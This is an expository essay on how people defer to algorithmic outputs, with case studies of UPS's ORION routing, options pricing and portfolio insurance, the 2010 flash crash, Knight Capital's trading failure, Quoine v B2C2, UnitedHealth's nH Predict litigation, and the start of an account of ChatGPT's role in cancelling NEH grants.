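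TDU also reported that ORION had sent drivers the wrong way down one-way streets and told them to deliver to both sides of divided roads that they could not cross. TDU expected UPS to fix some of these faults, but not the software's inability to allow for weather, accidents and closed roads. It advised drivers who received instructions that made no sense to raise the problem with management, "then work as directed" and record that a supervisor had given the order. A driver who did this would lose time on a bad route but could use the record to shift liability to the supervisor if anyone complained.

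UPS staff accept that some drivers can do better than ORION. Levis told Transport Topics in 2016 that a person and the technology together beat either alone, and the company said it encouraged drivers to improve on the sequence where they could. This encouragement is hard to reconcile with a measure that counts overrides. A driver who finds a shorter route may do well on mileage but still lose points for leaving the trace. The 85% target is also a weak measure of deference, since it includes stops that the driver would have made in the same order anyway.

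The union contract limits how UPS can use such data against a driver. TDU pointed out that the contract did not recognize ORION's targets and required only "a fair day's work for a fair day's pay". Earlier contracts restricted dismissals based solely on GPS data, but TDU's *Technology & Discipline* warned that this protection did not cover alleged dishonesty. In 2023 negotiators replaced "discharged" with "disciplined" in the draft of the Teamsters' *National Master United Parcel Service Agreement* (2023). A Teamsters summary (2023) says that UPS can no longer issue any discipline based solely on technology. The word "solely" still allows a manager to use a low trace figure alongside other evidence.

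### Does navigation by GPS weaken memory?

UPS deliberately removed the need for one navigational skill before it introduced ORION. Its van loaders used to memorize up to three base routes so they could arrange parcels in delivery order. From 2003 the company printed labels showing which van and shelf to use. This made it easier to change the plan and to hire loaders when good ones had become hard to find. New loaders also had no reason to learn the routes.

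Researchers have asked whether GPS has a similar effect on drivers' memory for places. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments where they had to find their way without GPS. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. The researchers retested 13 of them three years later, and spatial memory had declined more in those who had used GPS more since the first test.

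The second result is more informative because it comes from following the same people over time, but the sample is very small. With 13 people, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, compared with about 0.28 for 50 people. A study this small can therefore detect only strong relationships, and is likely to exaggerate the strength of any it finds.

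The 2024 paper *How is GPS used?* reviews research linking dependence on GPS to a poorer sense of direction, more anxiety about finding the way and more difficulty learning the layout of new places. This may be because people who rely on a device get too little practice at navigating. But people who get lost easily also have more reason to use GPS, which would produce the same correlations even if GPS did no harm.

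The results also depend on what researchers measure. In a 2022 eye-tracking study, *Does global positioning system-based navigation dependency make your sense of direction poor?*, people who depended heavily on GPS were about as fast and accurate as others on the spatial tasks, but they looked back at the target building more often during a pathfinding task in a city. This suggests they searched less efficiently or had more trouble remembering the building.

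All three papers compare people who chose how much to use GPS. A stronger test would randomly assign new drivers to learn a city with or without it, then take the devices away after several months and measure how well each group could find its way.

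## Automated trading and the orders it places

A UPS driver can leave the route that ORION prescribes and explain the decision afterwards. No one has a similar chance to overrule a trading program's order, because the program sends it directly and the exchange matches it within a fraction of a second. In the 1970s, traders received calculations on printed sheets that they were free to ignore.

### Prices on a sheet of paper

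A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed *strike price*. Economists had tried for years to calculate the value of this right. *An Equation and Its Worlds*, by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003), recounts that their formulas needed numbers nobody could measure, such as the return investors expected from the share. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula that did not need them, based on an argument they owed partly to Robert Merton.

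Szpiro (2012) lists its five inputs: the share's current price, the strike price, the time left, the risk-free interest rate and the volatility, which measures how much the share's returns vary. Suppose a share costs $100, the strike price is $100, the option has a year to run, the interest rate is 5% and the volatility is 20%. The formula gives

0.6368 × $100 − 0.5596 × $95.12 = $10.45.

The $95.12 is today's value of the $100 that the holder would pay in a year. The 0.5596 is the chance that the share ends the year above $100, assuming it grows on average at the risk-free rate. The 0.6368 is the *hedge ratio*. A trader who sells an option on 100 shares and buys about 64 of them is protected against small price changes, because a $1 rise loses the trader about $64 on the option and gains about $64 on the shares. Black and Scholes reasoned that a position without risk should earn only the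 risk-free rate, and this fixes the option's price. Two traders who disagree about whether the share will rise therefore get the same price if they agree on its volatility. A trader who expects volatility of 30% instead of 20% gets a price of $14.23.

Black sold sheets of these prices to traders, who used them to find options on the same share that were too expensive or too cheap relative to each other. They sold the expensive ones, bought the cheap ones and hedged the risk. No rule required anyone to charge the price on the sheet.

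Prices on the Chicago options exchange, which opened in 1973, initially differed from the formula's prices more than those in the older New York market had, so a good early fit does not explain why traders adopted the formula. By the second half of the decade the differences were too small to matter economically, and MacKenzie attributes this partly to traders using the formula.

The formula also made the new exchange more respectable. The exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that regulators had worried about gambling, and that this worry disappeared once options had a scientific-looking price.

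### Calculated numbers that oblige a firm to hold money

Regulators soon built the model into the rules on borrowing. The Federal Reserve's Regulation T barred investors from buying shares entirely on credit. Options market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, obtained an exemption for shares they held as a hedge, as long as their holdings stayed close to the model's hedge ratio. A market maker who had sold options on 10,000 shares at the ratio above could borrow the full cost of about 6,400 shares, but not of all 10,000. Black and Scholes had assumed that traders could borrow freely, and the exemption made that assumption true for market makers' hedges.

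Exchanges also use algorithms to set *margin*, the deposit traders must keep against possible losses. In 1988 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) introduced SPAN, a system that revalues a trader's futures and options under 16 combinations of price and volatility changes. The worst loss largely determines the margin. A trader whose worst loss is $80,000 must deposit roughly that amount, even if they are confident it won't happen, and a broker can close the positions of anyone who fails to pay.

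The Basel Committee, which drafts international standards for bank supervisors, adopted a similar approach in 1996. With their supervisor's approval, banks could use their own models to estimate *value at risk*, the loss they should exceed in only 1% of ten-day periods. They had to hold at least three times the average estimate as capital, so an average of $10 million required $30 million in capital. Supervisors also counted the days on which actual losses exceeded the model's daily estimate. Ten or more such days out of 250 raised the multiplier to four, and the requirement in this example to $40 million.

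Few other outputs in this history carried an automatic penalty for being wrong. The penalty was needed because the bank bound by the number also built the model, and underestimating risk would save it money. The committee's later standards replaced value at risk with the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, which reflects the size of extreme losses.

Such rules can also worsen a fall in prices. When prices drop, margin requirements rise for many traders at once, and those who cannot meet them have to sell.

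### Selling by formula in October 1987

*Portfolio insurance* used the hedge ratio as an instruction to sell. A pension fund could limit its losses by imitating an option, which meant holding fewer shares as prices fell. With the figures above, a fund protecting shares worth $100 each would keep 64 of every 100. If the price dropped to $90 the next day, the ratio would fall to 0.43 and the fund would have to sell another 21. In practice most funds sold stock index futures instead of shares, because these contracts, whose value follows the whole market, were cheaper and quicker to trade. People still placed many of the orders, but the formula determined how much they sold.

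Portfolio insurance, which uses a formula to set how much a fund sells as prices fall, works for one fund if others are willing to buy. By October 1987 it covered at least $60 billion of shares, and prices fell by about 10% in the days before Monday 19 October. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady estimated that the formulas required at least $12 billion of sales by the end of Friday 16 October, but that the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could guess that the insurers still had large sales to make.

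On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by 22.6%. According to the presidential task force that investigated the crash, portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares that day, more than 40% of futures volume excluding floor traders' trades for their own accounts. The task force laid much of the blame on a few institutions that sold regardless of price.

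The economist Richard Roll and others objected that markets also crashed in countries where hardly anyone used portfolio insurance. The formulas are therefore unlikely to have caused the worldwide fall, but they could still have made the American one faster. The gap between the $12 billion and the $4 billion also shows that fund managers had not followed their formulas exactly. Their delay may have slowed the fall the week before and left them with more to sell on Monday.

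After the crash, traders charged more for protection against large falls than Black and Scholes's formula implied. They still used the formula in reverse, entering an option's market price to find the volatility at which the formula would give that price. The finance professor Peter Tankov writes in *Black-Scholes* that traders no longer use the formula directly but that it gives them a common language. They kept it as a standard after they stopped believing its prices, much as FICO scores stayed on mortgage files after Fannie Mae stopped using them to judge borrowers.

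### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010 a fund could leave the timing and size of each order to a program. On the afternoon of 6 May that year, a mutual fund company wanted to hedge the shares it owned by selling E-mini futures, which track the S&P 500 share index. This account comes from the official report by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report at length.

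| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The company starts a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32–2:45 | The program sells about 35,000 contracts as the price falls rapidly |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders cover fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level that morning; CME's system pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the E-mini begins to recover, but many individual shares keep falling |
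| 3:08 | The E-mini and most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". If traders exchanged 10,000 contracts in a minute, it would then try to sell about 900. If volume tripled because trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, it would try to sell about 2,700, even though no new buyer had arrived. Its designers had treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, but volume was a poor guide that afternoon.

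A person could have slowed the sale when the price dropped. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the same fund manager had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, but had used both manual and automated execution for it.

The official report did not name the seller, though the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company said publicly in May that it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract and had not meant to disrupt the market, according to CNNMoney (2010). FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* describes one firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures market, argued that futures had been a "moderating factor" in a crisis centred on shares. CME had an obvious interest in saying so, although the E-mini did recover first.

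High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were also suspected of causing the crash. Kirilenko and his colleagues examined every E-mini account and found that these traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell. But the firms that stood between buyers and sellers never held more than 6,000 contracts in total, on the day of the crash or the three days before, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 whether or not they behaved as usual.

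Analysts also disagreed about how aggressively the program sold. The data company Nanex argued that the seller never submitted orders for immediate execution, but a study cited by Kirilenko and colleagues found that half of its sell orders were for immediate execution. In 2015 US authorities alleged that the London trader Navinder Sarao had also contributed to the crash by *spoofing*, or misleading other traders with orders he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to spoofing the following year. None of this rules out the official explanation, since a large sale is more dangerous when someone else is already distorting the market.

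### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The flash crash program followed its user's instructions. Two years later, a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, placed millions of unintended orders. The details about Knight come from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

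Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of the router's functions, Power Peg, counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked. If Power Peg were used on an order for 1,000 shares, it would now keep sending orders after all 1,000 had been bought.

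In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails citing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

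When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly and the eighth sent orders continuously. Staff tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

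There was little dispute over the technical cause, and the SEC put more weight on Knight's failure to limit the damage. At the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's staff had full authority to stop the program, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it.

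### When a machine-made trade is final

The losses in these episodes depended partly on which trades the exchanges let stand. Letting an exchange cancel trades makes mistakes less costly, but it also makes buying during a crash riskier, because buyers can no longer safely resell what they bought. Someone who buys a share for $5 and resells it for $30 will owe a share they no longer have if the exchange cancels only the first trade.

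During the flash crash, some shares traded for a penny. Market makers who had to quote a price at all times often entered a *stub quote*, a placeholder so far from the market price that they never expected anyone to accept it. When other orders disappeared, automatic sell orders reached the stub quotes. Minutes of a May 2010 meeting published by the SEC and CFTC (2010) describe one stock that stayed at its stub quote for ten seconds or more.

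After the crash, exchanges used their rules on "clearly erroneous" trades to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. price. If a share was worth $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15 was cancelled but a sale at $17 stood, and that seller lost $23 a share. The exchanges chose the threshold after the crash, so nobody could have known it when they traded. In the futures market, where the five-second pause had interrupted the fall, CME Group reported no cancelled or disputed stock index trades.

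At the time, US stock exchanges set in advance how far off a price had to be for a trade to be cancelled. For a single stock in normal trading hours, the threshold was 10% for prices up to $25, 5% for prices up to $50 and 3% above that. Thresholds were higher when many stocks moved at once. In Knight's case, so many stocks were affected that a price had to be at least 30% off, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks. A lower threshold would have moved part of Knight's loss to the people who had traded with it in good faith.

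Since 2013, US exchanges have also blocked trades outside a band around each stock's recent average price, and paused trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. This prevents many trades that the exchanges would otherwise have to cancel.

### Quoine v B2C2

Cryptocurrency exchanges had no such common rules, so Singapore courts decided a dispute about cancelled trades under the contract and the general law of mistake. Quoine ran an exchange and placed about 98% of the market-making orders on it, using a program that copied prices from other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update this program, which stopped placing orders. The remaining orders for trading ether against bitcoin ran out over six days.

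B2C2, a trading firm on the exchange, used software that calculated its prices from other traders' orders. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that the software could keep running if there were too few orders. This price was a placeholder, like a stub quote. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, because orders were scarce, Quoine's system wrongly classified two customers as unable to repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was now B2C2's fallback price. The customers paid 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth about 12 bitcoin, in 13 trades at about 250 times the market rate. One customer's account held only about 13.5 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

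Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". A risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this had never become part of the contract. Quoine's main defence was therefore *unilateral mistake*. A contract can be void if one side is mistaken about its terms and the other knows it, but it is hard to establish who knew what when the contract was formed between two programs.

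In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal held that the programmer's knowledge counts. Both programs were *deterministic*, always giving the same output for the same input, so the judges looked to the state of mind of the person who had written the instructions. They asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken person would accept it, and intending to profit from that mistake. Anything he learned later, up to the time of the trades, also counted. If he had noticed the empty order book on 18 April and left the software running to exploit it, Quoine would have had a much better case.

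The trial judge had found that Boonen chose the price mainly to keep his system running and protect it in unusual conditions. Boonen had reduced it from a very high number to 50 and then to 10, and did not know about Quoine's fault. The majority accepted these findings and held that the customers had been mistaken about whether the exchange would work properly, not about a term of the trades. B2C2 won on breach of contract but lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

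Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Boonen of B2C2 had already answered that question when he emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote, "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and said that people who use them do not agree to be bound by every obvious malfunction. He argued that the majority's approach would have required Boonen to foresee that a trade at his price could only result from a mistake.

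Mance's criticism has merit, because the majority's test can favour a programmer who never thinks about how a fallback price might be used. The majority replied that the email showed only what Boonen knew afterwards, and that the parties had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal. Mance would have protected those buyers and cancelled only B2C2's gain. That seems fairer between the two firms, but it leaves traders less sure which deals they can rely on. An exchange can avoid this choice by publishing a cancellation threshold in advance, as US stock exchanges had done, and Quoine was best placed to write one.

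The majority thought that existing contract law could adapt to such cases. The Law Commission of England and Wales considered the decision in its 2021 advice on contracts performed by computer code, and also saw no need for new legislation. The United Nations' 2024 model law on automated contracting is closer to Mance's view. It includes an optional rule that a party may not rely on an automated action if the other party could not reasonably have expected it and the first party knew or should have known that the other did not expect it. The Court of Appeal had left open whether cryptocurrency can be held on trust, and Singapore's High Court later held in *ByBit Fintech v Ho Kai Xin* (2023) that it can.

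The holding about programmers applies only to deterministic programs. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

### Limits, shut-off controls and a signature

Deciding whether a trade stands determines who bears the loss. Regulators have also tried to stop bad orders before they reach the market by making firms responsible for what their programs send. The SEC adopted its *market access rule* in November 2010, and it already applied to Knight in 2012. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates, and monitoring positions after the trades does not satisfy the rule.

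Knight's case was the SEC's first under the rule. According to SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The penalty was small beside the $460 million that Knight had already lost. The case probably mattered more for its effect on other firms, because it established that a broker can break the rule by lacking safeguards, even if the faulty orders were an accident. Most outputs in the earlier cases protected the people who followed them, whereas this rule exposes a firm to penalties if it lets its program run unchecked.

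European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 explicitly require a firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, an ability the rules call "kill functionality". The firm must also apply limits on the price, value and number of orders before they leave its systems.

The American rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure. Because of a drafting error, it stated only that the firm had "processes" for complying, and the SEC treated this omission as a separate violation. The reviews supporting the certificate had never considered whether the order router might malfunction.

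## Length-of-stay predictions in US health insurance

The insurer UnitedHealth says that a physician makes every decision to stop paying for a patient's nursing care. Patients suing the company say that an algorithm had in effect already determined the outcome.

The patients are enrolled in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days in a nursing home after a three-day hospital stay. Nursing homes had long kept some patients longer than necessary because longer stays earned them more. The company naviHealth offered to manage this care for insurers and share the savings. UnitedHealth bought it in 2020 for $2.5 billion.

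Much of what the public knows about naviHealth's methods comes from a 2023 series by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT, reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They relied on internal documents and on current and former employees, most of them anonymous.

### A forecast, a recommendation and a decision

naviHealth's software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of 6 million earlier ones. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to reach the toilet. Within minutes the software returns an estimated length of stay, along with the therapy and help at home the patient is likely to need. For a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it returned 17 days.

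STAT reports that the estimate is based on an average. Suppose ten similar patients had stayed 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 20, 25 and 32 days. Their average is 17, but four stayed longer, one for nearly twice as long. Past stays also reflect when patients left, which may not be when they were well enough to leave. Some go home because they can't pay, as the physician Ziad Obermeyer points out. naviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of the tool's accuracy.

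Care coordinators and medical directors can both act on the forecast. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that care coordinators, the company's term for case managers, are nurses or therapists who may approve more days but may not refuse them. Doubtful cases go to a medical director, a physician who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. The company says medical directors do not rely on nH Predict when they deny care. Coordinators use it to plan for discharge and to help choose the next review date, although they remain responsible for the schedule.

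In theory this favours the patient, since a single employee can extend a stay but only a physician can end it. The review date still matters because it determines when someone next considers ending the stay.

### A staff target of 1%

Internal documents obtained by STAT show that in 2022 naviHealth wanted case managers to keep stays within 3% of the length that nH Predict projected. It tightened the target to less than 1% for 2023.

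For a single 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours, and one extra day would exceed the forecast by 5%. But naviHealth applied the target to the total for a case manager's patients, so the case manager could balance a long stay against a short one. One case manager interviewed by STAT had 27 patients. If each had a 20-day forecast, the total would be 540 days, and the 1% target would allow about five extra days across all 27 patients, whereas the 3% target would have allowed about 16.

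One patient could use up that allowance. A nursing home association told a Senate inquiry about a patient whose predicted stay under nH Predict was 13.2 days, but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran for another 16 days. The 2023 target also counted patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient readmitted after five days of a predicted 20 would presumably have left the case manager 15 days to use for other patients.

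Even with good forecasts, a case manager would often miss such a target by chance. If the forecasts are right on average and individual stays have a standard deviation of eight days, the total for 27 unrelated patients has a standard deviation of 8 × √27, or about 42 days. A case manager who let everyone stay exactly as long as they needed would exceed the forecast total by more than 5.4 days about 45% of the time. Across 100,000 patients, this variation would be far below 1% of the total. The target is therefore a reasonable check on the forecasts for a whole company, but for one case manager it mostly measures luck or willingness to shorten stays.

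naviHealth told STAT that the target did rest on company-wide data, that it was one of several measures, and that missing it only led supervisors to look for reasons. However, the target appeared in a document setting out an individual case manager's goals, and a staff presentation tracked case managers against it month by month. Amber Lynch, a former case manager, said that her supervisors held her to it personally. The company dismissed her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. UnitedHealth called it false that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care".

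If staff did treat the forecast as a deadline, it would also have looked more accurate than it was, because patients would have left on the predicted day whether or not they had recovered.

### Evidence that physicians followed the forecast

A target for case managers cannot by itself end a patient's coverage, because a medical director must still agree. The clearest evidence about medical directors is the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. nH Predict estimated that she would need 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. She still could not dress herself or push a walker without help. A judge later called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative". But this was in 2019, before UnitedHealth owned naviHealth, and UnitedHealth was not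 Walter's insurer.

In 2021, naviHealth employees complained that physicians were ending payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, against the case managers' advice. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". naviHealth's management said that it was unaware of the complaints and that it trains physicians to read the whole file. In 2026 the company had about 122 medical directors and 2,000 care coordinators. A physician with too little time to study a file tends to approve whatever arrives with it, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of an overloaded superior.

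None of this gives a deference rate, because nobody has published how often naviHealth's clinicians disagreed with the forecast.

UnitedHealth's overall denial rate is also hard to interpret. *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (Morbey, 2026), a court filing for the patients, cites an October 2024 Senate report. According to that report, UnitedHealth refused 8.7% of claims for post-hospital care in 2019, the year it began using naviHealth, and 22.7% in 2022. But naviHealth brought other changes besides the forecast. Until November 2023, for example, its frontline reviewers could not approve nursing care for most people who already lived in nursing homes, and had to send those requests to a physician. Employees told STAT that the physicians usually refused them. The company disputed this and said such cases were complex.

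### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Gene Lokken was 91 when he fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*). His family and another family sued the company in November 2023, and they hope to represent patients nationwide. They allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from its predictions.

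In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims, including negligence and unfair insurance practices, as Hilton (2025) reports in *Minnesota judge*. Federal Medicare law overrides state law on those matters. Two claims, breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract, survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would make the decisions.

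The issue in the case is therefore whether UnitedHealth kept its promise about who would decide, not whether Lokken needed more care. In the SCHUFA case, European judges asked whether lenders drew strongly on a score. The Minnesota court may need similar evidence about how closely medical directors followed the forecast.

UnitedHealth wanted discovery to begin with evidence on whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and on 9 March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over much more. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers the following material, among other things.

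| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Policies and training on nursing-home claims since January 2017 | Policies for facilities where naviHealth does not use nH Predict |
| Documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians | The tool's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Savings it expected on this care from buying naviHealth | General figures on revenue and profit |
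| Records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors in this field | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth employees |

Elkins did not decide whether naviHealth uses the tool to determine coverage, and left that argument for later in the case.

The patients have since argued in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because their premiums were supposed to pay for review by clinicians. UnitedHealth wanted to use as a defence the *filed-rate doctrine*, which generally stops courts from reconsidering prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients objected that the company had raised this too late, but Elkins allowed it on 1 September, according to the *Scheduling Order* (2026).

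Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, and set a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. In September Elkins asked both sides to propose extensions, so these dates may change.

### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

Potter traces the "90% error rate" that news reports often cite for nH Predict to the lawsuit, which alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that about 90% of the denials they appealed were overturned. Potter also reports that across Medicare Advantage in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refused requests for advance approval of any kind of care, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded.

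The table shows both sets of figures applied to 10,000 denials. The calculations assume that the 0.2% is a share of denials and that appeals are always decided correctly.

| | Lawsuit's figures | All Medicare Advantage requests, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,200 |
| Overturned | 18 | 960 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,800 |
| Wrong, if every unappealed denial was right | 0.18% | 9.6% |
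| Wrong, if every unappealed denial was wrong | 99.98% | 97.6% |

The lawsuit's figures are consistent with almost any true error rate. People are probably more likely to appeal when a denial is plainly wrong, and if so, 90% is too high for denials as a whole. But some of the sickest patients can't manage an appeal, so many wrong denials may go unchallenged. To estimate the rate properly, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of all denials. Even that would measure errors in the insurer's decisions, and a physician can wrongly deny care when the forecast was sound.

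The 0.2% figure also looks too low for decisions to end a stay. STAT reports more than 227,000 fast-track appeals in 2022 against decisions to end rehabilitation services in Medicare Advantage. If 0.2% of such decisions were appealed, insurers would have made more than 113 million of them, in a programme with about 31 million members.

Whether a denial is overturned also depends on how far the patient can pursue an appeal, so a tally taken after the early appeals can count a denial as correct even if a judge later reverses it. After Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, nH Predict predicted a 15-day stay. UnitedHealth stopped paying, and she lost her first two appeals. She stayed for nearly three months, at a cost of almost $40,000, before a judge awarded her full payment.

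A successful appeal may also extend coverage by only a few days. A former case manager told STAT that supervisors had her request new medical records immediately so that the company could issue another denial. naviHealth replied that it may deny coverage again when an obstacle to going home has been resolved or when it disagrees with the reviewer. Lynch said her supervisor also told her that her patients appealed too often, which gave her another reason to avoid disputes but did not improve the original decisions.

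### Rules that require an individual decision

American law discouraged automatic cutoffs before nH Predict existed. In *Fox v. Bowen* (1987), a judge held that nursing-home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy, and that the government could not let unauthorized "blanket rules" defeat valid claims.

In April 2023 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied this principle to software. From January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers must decide whether care is necessary based on "the circumstances of the specific individual", and may not rely on an algorithm that does not account for them. CMS told STAT that insurers may still use software to predict a length of stay, but may not end care based on the prediction alone and must have a qualified clinician reassess the patient first.

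The word "alone" does not resolve the hardest case, in which a physician reads the file briefly and then agrees with the forecast. That physician has reassessed the patient, and an auditor would struggle to tell the decision from an independent one. Staff targets are easier to check because they leave written records. They also give clinicians a reason to agree with the forecast before opening the file.

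States have also begun to pass laws aimed at AI-driven denials. *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, cites California's Physicians Make Decisions Act as an example. Requiring a physician to make the decision would not have changed naviHealth's formal procedure, which already allowed only physicians to refuse care. State laws may also have little effect on Medicare Advantage, since federal law preempted most of the state-law claims in *Lokken*.

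naviHealth did change some practices around the time of the federal rule. UnitedHealth says that care coordinators stopped using nH Predict for advance approvals in May 2023, a month after CMS announced the rule. On 8 November, less than two months before it took effect, managers told reviewers that they no longer had to work within "very strict parameters" on requests for nursing care. The company attributed the November change to an internal review and denied that federal scrutiny had prompted it. The timing suggests that the rule helped, but the Senate had also begun investigating and STAT had been publishing its findings, so their effects are hard to separate.

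There is less evidence of change for patients already in nursing homes. UnitedHealth said in February 2026 that coordinators still used the forecast to help set review dates. Carol Clemens, a plaintiff, alleges that the company stopped paying on 15 February 2024, after the rule took effect, although her doctor had ordered rehabilitation until the end of the month. One disputed case cannot show whether such cutoffs became rarer. The records that Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce might, because they cover the years before and after the rule, but ArentFox Schiff notes that they will not be public.

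## ChatGPT and the cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 US officials cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded. For many of them, officials had a one-line reason written by ChatGPT, OpenAI's language model service. The patients suing UnitedHealth are still trying to establish how closely its physicians followed a forecast, but the scholars and associations who sued over the grants obtained internal spreadsheets, emails and testimony. The federal judge Colleen McMahon used this evidence to reconstruct what had happened, and ruled against the government on 7 May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

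### Staff ratings, keywords and a prompt

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as far as the law allowed. NEH staff reviewed the grants awarded since President Biden took office in January 2021 and listed each one as high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to DEI and a few related subjects. This review did not lead to any cancellations.

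On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created to cut spending, met NEH's leaders. Neither man had experience awarding grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and made a spreadsheet with categories called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting Cavanaugh sent Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, a list of 1,295 Biden-era grants. About $322 million of the grant money was unspent, and Cavanaugh wrote that it could "presumably be clawed back".

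NEH handed over the staff ratings the next day. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's short description, its size and whether any money was left. They did not read the applications.

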